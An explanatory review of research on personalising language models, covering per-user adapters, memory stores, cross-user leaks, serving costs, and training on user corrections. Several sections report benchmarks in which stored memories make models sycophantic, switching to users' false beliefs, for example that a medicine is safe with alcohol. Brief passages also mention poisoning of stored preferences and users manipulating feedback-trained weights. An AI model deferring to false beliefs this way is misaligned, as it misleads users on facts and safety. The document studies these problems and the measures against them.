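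Kim and Kim tested the method on abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 consumers, each sorted by date. They scored the output by how many words it shared with what the person had written, on a scale from 0 to 1. For abstracts, an adapter trained on everything scored 0.300, one trained on a random 30% scored 0.312, and one trained on the selected 30% scored 0.324. For reviews, the scores were 0.309, 0.312 and 0.313. The rule helped with abstracts but barely beat random selection for reviews.

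The score doesn't measure whether a text is true. "This medicine is safe with alcohol" is fluent, and it would score well if the adapter had not yet learned it. The rule could also skip true corrections. If a function was renamed after the main model was trained, that model would assign a low probability to the new name. SPRInG therefore suits changes in style and interests better than corrections of fact. Kim and Kim themselves warn that strong personalization can create echo chambers and that attackers could poison a user's stored preferences.

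### Leaks between users

A user's memories are private only if other users' searches never return them. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie every memory to one account. The memory system Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical database and filters them by labels such as the user ID, which keeps them separate as long as every search applies the filter.

Similarity alone cannot identify the right user's entry, because another user's "My cardiologist is Dr Patel" may match Maya's question as well as her own note does. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. In Lin and colleagues' MemLeak experiments, which used invented users, searches of a pooled store returned other users' entries. A system could block such a leak by keeping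 each user's entries in a separate partition, filtering by owner during the search, or checking the owner of each result before it reaches the model. Using more than one of these methods would protect users if a programmer forgot a filter.

Addressed rows have a similar weakness. An address depends only on the words, so two users who both say "My cardiologist is Dr" would write to the same rows, although Li's paper says that different users' facts land at different addresses. When Li loaded every user's rows at once, 46% of the tests for leaks between users found one. When the server loaded only the current user's rows, the rate was 6.1% (7 of 114 tests). Li attributes those seven to users who happened to share an answer, such as the same favourite spice.

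Li also tried adding the user's ID to the hash, so that all users' rows could stay in the table at once. Leaks fell to 0.5% or less, but with 30 users and 100 facts each, the model recalled only 34.5% of the users' own facts. For now, addressed rows, like per-user LoRAs, are private because the server loads only one user's at a time.

### The cost of serving many adapters

A per-user LoRA in Li's experiments took 14.2 megabytes, so a million users would need 14.2 terabytes, compared with about 100 gigabytes for addressed rows. Several ordinary disks could hold either. The harder problem is loading the right adapter into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) when a user sends a request.

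A server saves time by processing many users' requests together. It can multiply all their inputs by W in one operation, but *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the server cannot include BA in that multiplication because BA differs for each user. Adapters also take up GPU memory needed for the *KV cache*, the stored calculations that let a model continue a text without processing it again from the start. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) points out that when this memory is full, a request whose adapter is not loaded has to wait.

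*Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 adapters and then with 256. With the larger number, a server that kept swapping adapters in and out of GPU memory slowed from 98 requests a second to 81, and one that held them all in memory slowed from 78 to 46. Better software can recover some of the lost speed. With 128 adapters, *LoRazor* (2026) handled 2.55 times as many requests as vLLM, a widely used serving program, on one model and 3.02 times as many on another.

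Training is also expensive. Dennis and colleagues estimate that their pipeline costs about $5 per user per night on rented hardware, or roughly $150 a month. A user with a suitable graphics card would pay only for the generated examples and electricity, but training took 8.2 hours on a high-end consumer card.

### Shared components and an eight-number user code

Much of what each private LoRA adapter stores may be the same for everyone. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained separately for different users. In that comparison, 32 directions of change found in one group's adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, while random directions accounted for less than 1%.

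The LINEUP system therefore shares most of the extra weights across users. It has 32 small adapters, trained jointly on many users. It uses the user's history to narrow down which adapters are relevant, and combines four of them for each request. Only a code c of eight numbers is trained for Maya. The model adds Vc to its internal state, where V is a matrix that all users share.

LINEUP's code for each user takes up 16 bytes, while each private LoRA in the same tests had 4.19 million weights. For 1,024 users, the shared parts and codes would need about 151 megabytes in total, while private LoRAs would need 8.6 gigabytes. LINEUP also had the best average results on all six tasks tested, which included tagging films and writing headlines in a user's style. In film tagging, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for private LoRAs. It still scored 63.4% without the user code, so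 most of the benefit came from choosing well among the shared adapters. That choice depends on the user's history, which the system must keep or summarise in addition to the 16 bytes.

These tasks measure taste and habit, and the code is far too small to serve as a memory for facts. In plain text, its 16 bytes would just fit "Dr Elena Vasquez", with no room to say who she is. A system that used LINEUP for Maya's writing style would still need to store her cardiologist's name elsewhere.

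### Replacing the main model

An adapter consists of adjustments to one particular set of weights, so it may stop working when a company updates the model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that run on phones. One of the upgrades it tests, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, reduces the layers from 28 to 24 and expands the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so the old adapter no longer fits.

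They trained personal adapters for 19 people who tag films, then upgraded the main model. Starting again with the phone maker's general adapter reduced accuracy by 15.4 percentage points on that upgrade and 12.1 on a larger one. In a third case, only the main model's weights changed, not its structure, so the old adapter still loaded. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the model got wrong 23% of the answers it had previously got right. *ReLoRA* (2026) likewise found that how well an old adapter works depends on how the main model has changed.

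Retraining on the user's original choices more than restored the lost accuracy, but it requires the phone to have kept those choices. With Heirloom, the phone instead runs the old personal model on stored film descriptions, records the probability it gives each tag, and trains a new adapter to match those probabilities. On all three upgrades to a new generation of model, this maintained accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the transfer took 38 minutes and used 20% of the phone's battery.

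The new adapter also learns the old one's mistakes. If Maya's old adapter had learned the wrong cardiologist, Heirloom would train the new one to repeat the error, and there might be no original record left to check it against. Deleting her original choices does not remove them from the adapter, and Chen and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in a LoRA's training data.

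Addressed rows would also need rewriting for a new model, because their values work only with the table they were written for. This would be quick if the system had kept the facts as text, since writing 100 facts took about 44 seconds in Li's tests. Maya could also use that text to find and correct the wrong name before it went into the new model.

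## How a personal memory can confirm a user's false beliefs

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a medicine is safe with alcohol. The assistant disagrees, but the memory software saves only the note "User considers the medicine safe with alcohol." A month later, the user asks what to drink at a wedding. The software adds the note to the model's input, and the model suggests a wine. The user takes this as independent confirmation that the medicine is safe with alcohol, although the suggestion relied on the user's own claim.

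Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why such agreement would mislead even a careful reasoner. Their reasoner follows Bayes' rule, under which the new belief in a hypothesis h after seeing evidence d is

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h).

This works if d comes from the world. If the assistant picks d to fit what the user already believes, d would have appeared whether or not the belief was true, so it shouldn't change the user's confidence. A user who doesn't know this will still update. For example, someone who is 60% sure of the medicine claim might assume that each agreeing answer is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After three such answers they would be 98% sure, without having learned anything about whether the claim is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such users gets no closer to the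 truth on average, while each person grows more certain of the hypothesis they started with.

The researchers also tested this on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot showed the person a new sequence. When the sequences came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. When an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the sequences, only 5.9% did. The result was similar (8.4%) when the researchers told the model to confirm each guess. The game was one short conversation without memory. A memory could carry the same bias into later conversations, when the user may have forgotten where the claim came from.

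### From a stored misconception to a wrong answer

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stored belief changes a later answer. Its benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a misconception, or a questionable moral norm, that pointed to one particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation between an assistant and a user who held that view. Finally, the tested model answered the original question with no history, with the whole conversation in its input, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation.

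The researchers counted the questions that the model got right without any history. Sycophancy is the percentage of these on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science: sycophancy | Science: accuracy | Moral: sycophancy | Moral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3 | 87.9 | 1.0 | 94.8 |
| Whole conversation | 1.1 | 87.9 | 5.7 | 89.7 |
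| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 85.7 | 18.1 | 78.6 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 86.3 | 34.3 | 62.3 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 85.7 | 41.2 | 55.7 |

The first row is not zero, presumably because the model's answers vary a little between runs.

Memory lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on science questions by about two percentage points. The harm was much greater on moral questions, and it appeared in other models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrongly agreeing with the user rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. But the moral questions have only two possible answers, so every mistake counts as agreement with the user. They also test whether a model defers to someone's values rather than whether it repeats a factual error. The science results are therefore a better guide to the medicine claim.

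### What extraction leaves out

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to extraction, which tends to keep what the user claimed and drop the assistant's objection. In one test on the moral questions, they compared an assistant that supported the user's view with one that criticised it. Criticism reduced later sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens per conversation and evidently included little of the assistant's criticism.

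The effect was much larger when the simulated user accepted the criticism and retracted the claim. Sycophancy then fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. In the medicine example, the memory might omit the assistant's warning but would probably keep the user's reply, "You're right, I'll avoid alcohol."

Extraction increases sycophancy, but so does presenting a conversation as memories. In another comparison on moral questions, sycophancy was 12.6% when the model received the conversation with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memories. Brevity doesn't seem to be the main cause, because prose summaries of various lengths produced less sycophancy than extracted notes.

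### Correct memories also fix wrong answers

Memory's influence is useful when the user is right. Bensal and colleagues gave some simulated users correct beliefs and looked at questions the model had at first got wrong. With Mem0's notes, the model switched to the right answer on 38% of the science questions it had missed and 87% of the moral ones.

From these figures, we can roughly estimate when Mem0 helps more than it harms. Without history, GPT-5.2 got 12% of the science questions and 5% of the moral questions wrong, so correct beliefs would raise its accuracy by about 4.5 points on either set. False beliefs lowered it by 2.2 points on science questions and 39 points on moral ones. Mem0 would therefore improve accuracy if more than about a third of users' stored beliefs were true for science questions, or about nine in ten for moral questions. This assumes that users are as likely to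 be right on questions the model gets wrong as on other questions, which is optimistic for hard science questions.

Putting the whole conversation in the prompt worked better than Mem0 on science. It fixed 40% of the wrong answers when users were right and did not lower accuracy when users were wrong. But a system can't put years of conversation into every prompt, so it needs a way to choose what to keep.

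### Personal history as a distraction

A personal history can also produce errors when it contains no false belief. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define a *personalisation-induced hallucination* as a wrong answer that the model would have got right without the user's history. If x is the question, u the history and y* the correct answer, one occurs when

argmax p(y | x, u) ≠ y* and argmax p(y | x) = y*,

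where argmax picks the model's most probable answer.

Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 questions that require a user's history and 500 factual questions that do not. They chose factual questions that resemble the user's past conversations but can't be answered from them. PFQABench therefore mainly tests whether a user's history distracts the model, whereas MIST tests whether the model defers to a mistaken user.

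Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learning, using small language models in place of human students. The simulated students questioned a larger model, which acted as the teacher, until they thought they understood a topic. Their final answers were on average 10.5% less accurate when the teacher had access to a personal history. However, the researchers told the ordinary teacher to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and told the personalised one to answer concisely from the chat history. Either the personal history or the difference in instructions could have caused the drop.

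Their proposed fix, called FPPS, changes the model's internal state while it answers:

1. Before deployment, the developer finds the layer of the model at which adding the history most changes the probability of the right answer.
2. At that layer, a small classifier estimates the probability r that the history is distorting the answer.
3. If r is above a threshold, the software subtracts the change that the history made to the internal state. Otherwise it adds γ(r − 0.5)s, where s is a direction that favours factual answers over history-based ones and γ sets the strength. When r is below 0.5, this pushes the model towards using the history.

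On Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved history, this method raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on personal questions fell from 35.6% to 34.8%. The 8.8% is so low partly because the prompt told the model to answer from the chat history. The classifier's task may also have been easy. Sun and colleagues trained it to separate trivia questions that the history had led the model to get wrong from questions about the user that the history had helped it answer, so it could have succeeded by recognising the type of question. "Can I drink with my medicine?" is harder to classify because the answer depends on both pharmacology and which medicine the user takes. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, which outside developers don't have for models such as GPT-5.2.

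### When a model should ignore a memory

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, divide the problem into five tasks. In three of them, a relevant memory should not decide the answer:

- A user's fondness for a city is not evidence that it is the capital.
- A preference for concise writing does not apply to a team report that requires detail.
- A favourite laptop should not outrank one with better specifications when the user asks which is better.

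In the other two tasks, the model should use a memory, but it must notice when a newer preference has replaced an older one.

Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the objective questions correctly. With each of seven memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56.3% and 63.4%. Giving it the full dialogue also reduced accuracy, to 61.7%, so better extraction would not have been enough. In tests of three memory systems with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the memory system had retrieved the right information. One system, A-Mem, retrieved both the old and the updated preference in almost 99% of the update cases, yet the model answered only 24% of those correctly. When a user corrects a memory, the system therefore needs to delete or clearly replace the old entry, because the model may follow the old one if both remain.

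*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. The median across 18 models was 53% on tests of leakage between unrelated subjects and 97% on tests of sycophancy. The researchers searched for memories and questions that caused failures, and they counted a model as failing if any one of three answers was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on leakage (4%) and sycophancy (59%), but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed in only 4% of those cases but in all of the sycophancy tests.

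Even an accurate profile can make a model less likely to correct a user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that contained a false claim related to the user's interests. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to such claims, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. Across all the benchmark's tests, which also covered irrelevant and repetitive uses of memory, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. The models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

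### Do people end up in echo chambers?

All of these benchmarks measure what models write. For an echo chamber to form, people would have to become more certain of their views, disagree more with each other or see less opposing evidence.

Simulations are a poor substitute for studies of real users. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), agents ended up more polarised when the software showed them their own earlier opinions, with a score of 2.990 compared with 2.695. The agents were language models, so the result may only mean that such models tend to stay consistent with their prompts.

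Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran a more realistic test using two weeks of conversations collected from 38 people. They asked models for personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from each person's conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The study did not test whether the agreeable advice changed anyone's mind.

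The most direct human test of memory is a randomised trial by Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. At the end, everyone did a task in which the AI suggested new uses for a household object. People in the memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no memory. They may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the researchers did not correct that result for multiple comparisons. The trial did not measure factual beliefs, and it lasted only five days, while a memory can last for months.

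Other experiments measured changes of mind without testing memory. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing and forecasting. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would drive choices apart. A deliberately more sycophantic version moderated choices less, but it did not polarise people compared with having no chat.

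This seems to conflict with the number game, but people in the game had little to go on except examples that fitted their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was agreeable, but it also supplied facts and counterarguments. If a personal memory led the assistant to leave out its objections, an ordinary conversation would become more like the game.

Several other studies found that conversations with AI can move people away from their starting views. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), discussing policy with language models changed the opinions of 4,088 Americans in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their views. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, using a control group that chatted about unrelated topics. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026)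 found a similar benefit from a single conversation, but it did not last, whereas a stored false belief can return in every session.

There is also evidence of harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model than people who consulted an anti-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. Disagreeing with users doesn't always work, either. In an exploratory analysis of 336 people's conversations, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found signs that people with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot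 disagrees.

An assistant can also narrow what people see without agreeing with them. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports a live experiment in which people who searched for events through an AI chat saw a narrower part of the catalogue. They asked for what they expected to find, and the system returned the closest matches. A memory of past interests could narrow the results further, though the experiment did not test that.

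The evidence from human experiments does not support the claim that AI assistants generally trap people in echo chambers. But none of these experiments stored a participant's mistake and then checked, weeks later, how firmly the person believed it, so they leave open whether personal memory entrenches particular false beliefs.

### Tailoring style and tailoring facts

Memory can be useful without making answers less accurate. If a user likes short answers in plain English, the assistant can say "Don't drink with this medicine" without a paragraph on liver enzymes. Personal circumstances can also justify different advice, since someone with liver disease may need a stricter warning. But a user's opinion about whether the medicine is safe should not change the answer, although it is a good reason to explain the danger more carefully.

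Framing falls between style and fact. Jain and colleagues distinguish *agreement sycophancy* (excessive approval) from *perspective sycophancy* (describing an issue from the user's point of view). Participants rated political explanations written with and without their conversation history. When the model had correctly inferred a person's politics, the explanations reflected that person's views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Even if every sentence in such an explanation is true, the user might miss the best arguments on the other side.

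A memory store could label each entry as a style preference, a personal circumstance or a claim about the world. A claim such as "User considers the medicine safe with alcohol" would then enter the prompt, if at all, as something the user had said and the assistant had disputed. Labels would not solve the whole problem, because even ordinary personal details can make a model more deferential, as OP-Bench shows. *Memadapter* (2026) gives the same reason for arguing that filtering out false memories is not enough.

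### How well the mitigations work

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0: warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions, making the extraction step read the assistant's messages as well as the user's, or replacing the extracted notes with summaries of the conversation. The table's last column gives accuracy on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations. All figures are percentages.

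| Version | Science: sycophancy | Moral: sycophancy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4 | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Assistant's messages included | 2.2 | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| Summaries instead of notes | 1.3 | 12.8 | 75.7 |

Summaries worked best, but this version could not update an old summary when the user changed their mind, so contradictions would build up over time. The researchers included the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's, and the notes often recorded the misconception and its correction as the user's single, confused opinion. The researchers recommend, but have not yet tested, an extraction step that keeps the user's messages separate from the assistant's.

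Warnings and filters often make memory less useful. Xiang and colleagues found that a cautionary instruction helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash follow evidence that conflicted with a memory, but reduced its accuracy on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 percentage points. Asking "Are you sure?" made the model worse on average in all four set-ups. Pulipaka and colleagues tried retrieving only memories that closely matched the question. The strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, which is little better than switching memory off. When another model chose the memories, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with five methods that check or compress memories after retrieval.

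Sharma, Dlugosz and Zhou (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested a gate that keeps, rewrites or drops each memory. It preserved substantially more accuracy on MemSyco-Bench than removing all memories did. They also tried steering the models' internal states away from sycophancy, but could not show that this improved results further. Any such gate has to identify which memories will do harm, and this is difficult. When Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it from the question and the stored notes, most did only modestly better than chance.

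Another option, which follows from Sun and colleagues' definition, is for the system to answer the factual part of a question both with and without the user's memory and compare the two answers. This would roughly double the computation per answer, but it would catch the medicine claim whenever the model would answer correctly without the memory. It would also flag the renamed function if the model's training data ended before version 3, even though the user would be right. Because a disagreement wouldn't show which answer is correct, the system would still have to consult the medicine's leaflet or the library's documentation.

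## Training shared weights on users' corrections

By training the shared weights on users' corrections, a company can give everyone the benefit of some corrections that would otherwise help only the users who made them. For example, programmers would not each have to report the same renamed function.

### The case for learning from deployment

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI laboratories discard their most valuable data. Much of their progress now comes from *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned a high score more likely. This works best when thousands of copies of the model can attempt the same task in identical simulations. No laboratory can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times, so Patel thinks models will have to learn the skills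 these require from scarce experience on the job.

Deployment provides that experience by showing what people use a model for and where it fails. Patel estimates that a laboratory uses 30% to 50% of its computing to serve users, and complains that this does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

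OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on consumer chats, so "throwing away" is too strong a description of what happens to users' corrections. The complaint fits better with what a model works out during a long session, which disappears unless someone saves it.

Patel also gives the main reply to his argument. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but six months of work might one day fit into a model's input, so the model could learn the job without any change to its weights. Changing the weights can also overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, shares Patel's concern, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems.

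Patel answers that long inputs take up too much memory. He estimates that the model Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per input token, while its weights store only about 0.075 bits per token of training data. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights makes a model keep general lessons and discard the transcript.

Even if processing long inputs eventually takes little compute, each input helps only the user whose work it contains. To apply lessons from one user's corrections to other users, a company still needs shared weights or a shared text store.

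Patel's argument only partly supports pooling users' corrections. He points out that weight updates need enormous numbers of examples, so every successful product that keeps learning from use has taught its model the same thing for all users. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions people accept. Patel says the details of a particular company or job can't go into a shared training run. For those, he wants models that learn different things for different users, but he has not yet seen anyone ship one.

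He also imagines an agent in 2027 that works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up, after which the main model absorbs what the agent learned. That would be a very coarse form of promotion, because with one thumbs up the user would approve the new function name along with any mistake they had not noticed.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

The simplest way to train on conversations is to fine-tune a model to reproduce the assistant's answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model's score on IFEval, a test of whether answers follow precise instructions, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. The drop is unsurprising, because older and weaker models had written some of the answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Training needs to use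 the user's reply to work out what was wrong with the answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do this by *hindsight self-distillation*, in which the model acts as its own teacher:

1. The system records the conversation up to the user's latest prompt, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o.
2. The model calculates the probability of each token of y given x, as it did when it wrote the answer.
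3. It calculates the same probabilities again with o added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide.
4. Training makes each token more likely if its probability rose in the second calculation, and less likely if it fell.

The signal for each token is

log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x),

where π is the probability that the model gives to that token after the earlier tokens of the answer. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, and nobody has to rate the old one.

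In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The paper shows the resulting signal as colours rather than numbers, so the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability after the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
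| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

With these numbers, nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. After the comma, "water is wet" is a natural continuation, so the later tokens lose little probability. A single score for the whole answer would also have penalised "YES", the part the user wanted.

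After training, the model sees only x. It should therefore stop sooner when anyone asks for YES or NO, without needing the complaint.

### Results on real chats and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. WildFeedback is a subset of roughly 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of conversations picked at random from WildChat. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores as percentages.

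| Test | What determines the score | Before training | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | An AI judge's preference | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | An AI judge's preference | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | An AI judge's preference | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| IFEval | Whether the answer obeys checkable instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
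| MMLU-Pro | Right answers to knowledge questions | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected chats slightly improved every score. Training on the random chats brought smaller gains on three tests and small losses on the other two, so it helps to select conversations that contain feedback.

The IFEval result is the best evidence of a general improvement, because everyone who gives a precise instruction wants the model to follow it. The judged tests are harder to interpret, since an AI judge may reward a correct answer or just a pleasing style. For Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score rose by 8.2 points, but IFEval rose by only 1.3, MMLU-Pro was almost unchanged, and maths and coding fell by 1.2, so much of its AlpacaEval gain was probably a change in style. Training did not make Qwen3-8B more truthful either. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions,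 was 36.6% before training and 36.5% after.

The same method adapts quickly to one person's taste. A simulated user who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners gave Qwen3-4B feedback on each summary it wrote. After 50 interactions, an AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions more than 95%. The trained model matched or beat a model whose prompt described the user's preferences in full. But the simulated user and the judge were the same model, and the researchers told the judge to ignore factual errors.

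When the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. That is useful if one person changes their mind, but if two people with opposite tastes took turns correcting the same weights, the model might follow whoever had corrected it last. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences, including avoiding emojis and leaving out empty praise, one after another without losing the earlier ones.

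Many follow-up messages contain no feedback. In one example, the model drafts an email and the user asks, "What is 27*4?" The question barely changes the probabilities of the tokens in the email, so training would barely change the weights. The signal after a change of subject was sometimes slightly positive, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could slightly reinforce that answer.

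Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method does not distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. If a user insists that a medicine is safe with alcohol, and the claim persuades the model when it rereads its answer, training could make the model less likely to warn against combining them.

### Teaching what the model never writes

Hindsight scoring works on an answer the model has already written, which limits how well it can teach a new fact. If the answer contains the old function name, training can make that name less likely, but the model gets no practice writing the new name in full.

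In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each maths problem 128 times, then trained them with hints that they would not have during the test. Training that scored the model's own answers worked well on problems it already solved more than 60% of the time, but barely helped on problems it had never solved. On those problems, training on new answers written with the hint helped a lot.

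The researchers also taught models invented facts, such as the name of a fictional person's coach, with answers 4 to 32 tokens long. Models trained on their own answers learned the short ones first and the long ones much later, because a model can learn the later words of an answer only once it has begun to produce the earlier ones. Training on answers written by the teacher avoided this delay, but it gives the model practice at continuing the teacher's text, when in use it has to continue its own.

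*Localised context distillation* combines the two. The model finds the faulty part of its answer and writes a hint about how to fix it. With the hint in view, it rewrites only that part, continuing from the original text before it. The model is then trained to produce the new passage without the hint. For the renamed function, it would keep the code before the mistake and be trained to write the new name where it had used the old one.

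The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight maths benchmarks from 31.8% to 48.0%, compared with 42.4% for the best competing method. On programming problems, the score rose from 13.0% to 17.2%, compared with 14.6%. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the success rate rose from 22.9% to 33.1%, compared with 25.6%. The method also changed the weights less than the two standard kinds of distillation did, which may reduce the risk of forgetting.

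These are gains in competence, since the tasks have answers that a computer can check. But the feedback came from reference solutions, expert explanations, program output and task results, not from users. If a mistaken user gave the hint, a method that teaches new behaviour better would presumably also teach the mistake better.

### Learning from replies in OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can work with files and other software on a user's computer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that trains the model behind it while people use it. When the user replies, or a program returns a result, a separate judge model extracts up to two signals:

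- *A score.* The judge decides whether the last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). If the user has to ask the same question again, the action was probably bad.
- *A hint.* If the reply explains what to do differently, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short instruction. The model recalculates the probabilities in its answer with this hint in the prompt, much as in hindsight self-distillation.

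The score is available more often, but the hint shows which parts of the answer to change. The system trains on both, with two safeguards against erratic updates. It generates three hints and chooses the one that best preserves the model's most likely words. It also limits how much a change in any one token's log probability can count. In the tests with personal assistants, the limit was 1, so the −3.00 for the comma in the example above would count as −1.

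*OpenClaw-RL* can train one user's model or a shared one, depending on the setup. According to its project page, users of the personal version host their own model, so their feedback changes only their own copy. This has the same scope as a per-user adapter but takes much more computing power. The experiments used eight GPUs to serve and train a model with 4 billion parameters. The general version trains one model on the results of tasks, such as fixing software or operating a desktop, that run on many cloud computers. Most of the feedback in this version comes from program output and test results, and everyone who uses the finished model gets the changes.

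The system also lets several people share one model. Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-generated, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions the model needed before it met each user's preferences without a reminder.

| Simulated user | Separate weights | Shared weights | Separate Mem0 memory |
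|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 19.2 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 11.8 | 8.2 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 14.0 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Average | 15.0 | 10.3 | 15.1 |

When each person's feedback was used separately, training the weights was on average no faster than keeping notes in Mem0. Sharing the weights across users cut the number of sessions by almost a third, while sharing barely changed Mem0's results. Part of the gain may come from training on three people's feedback instead of one person's.

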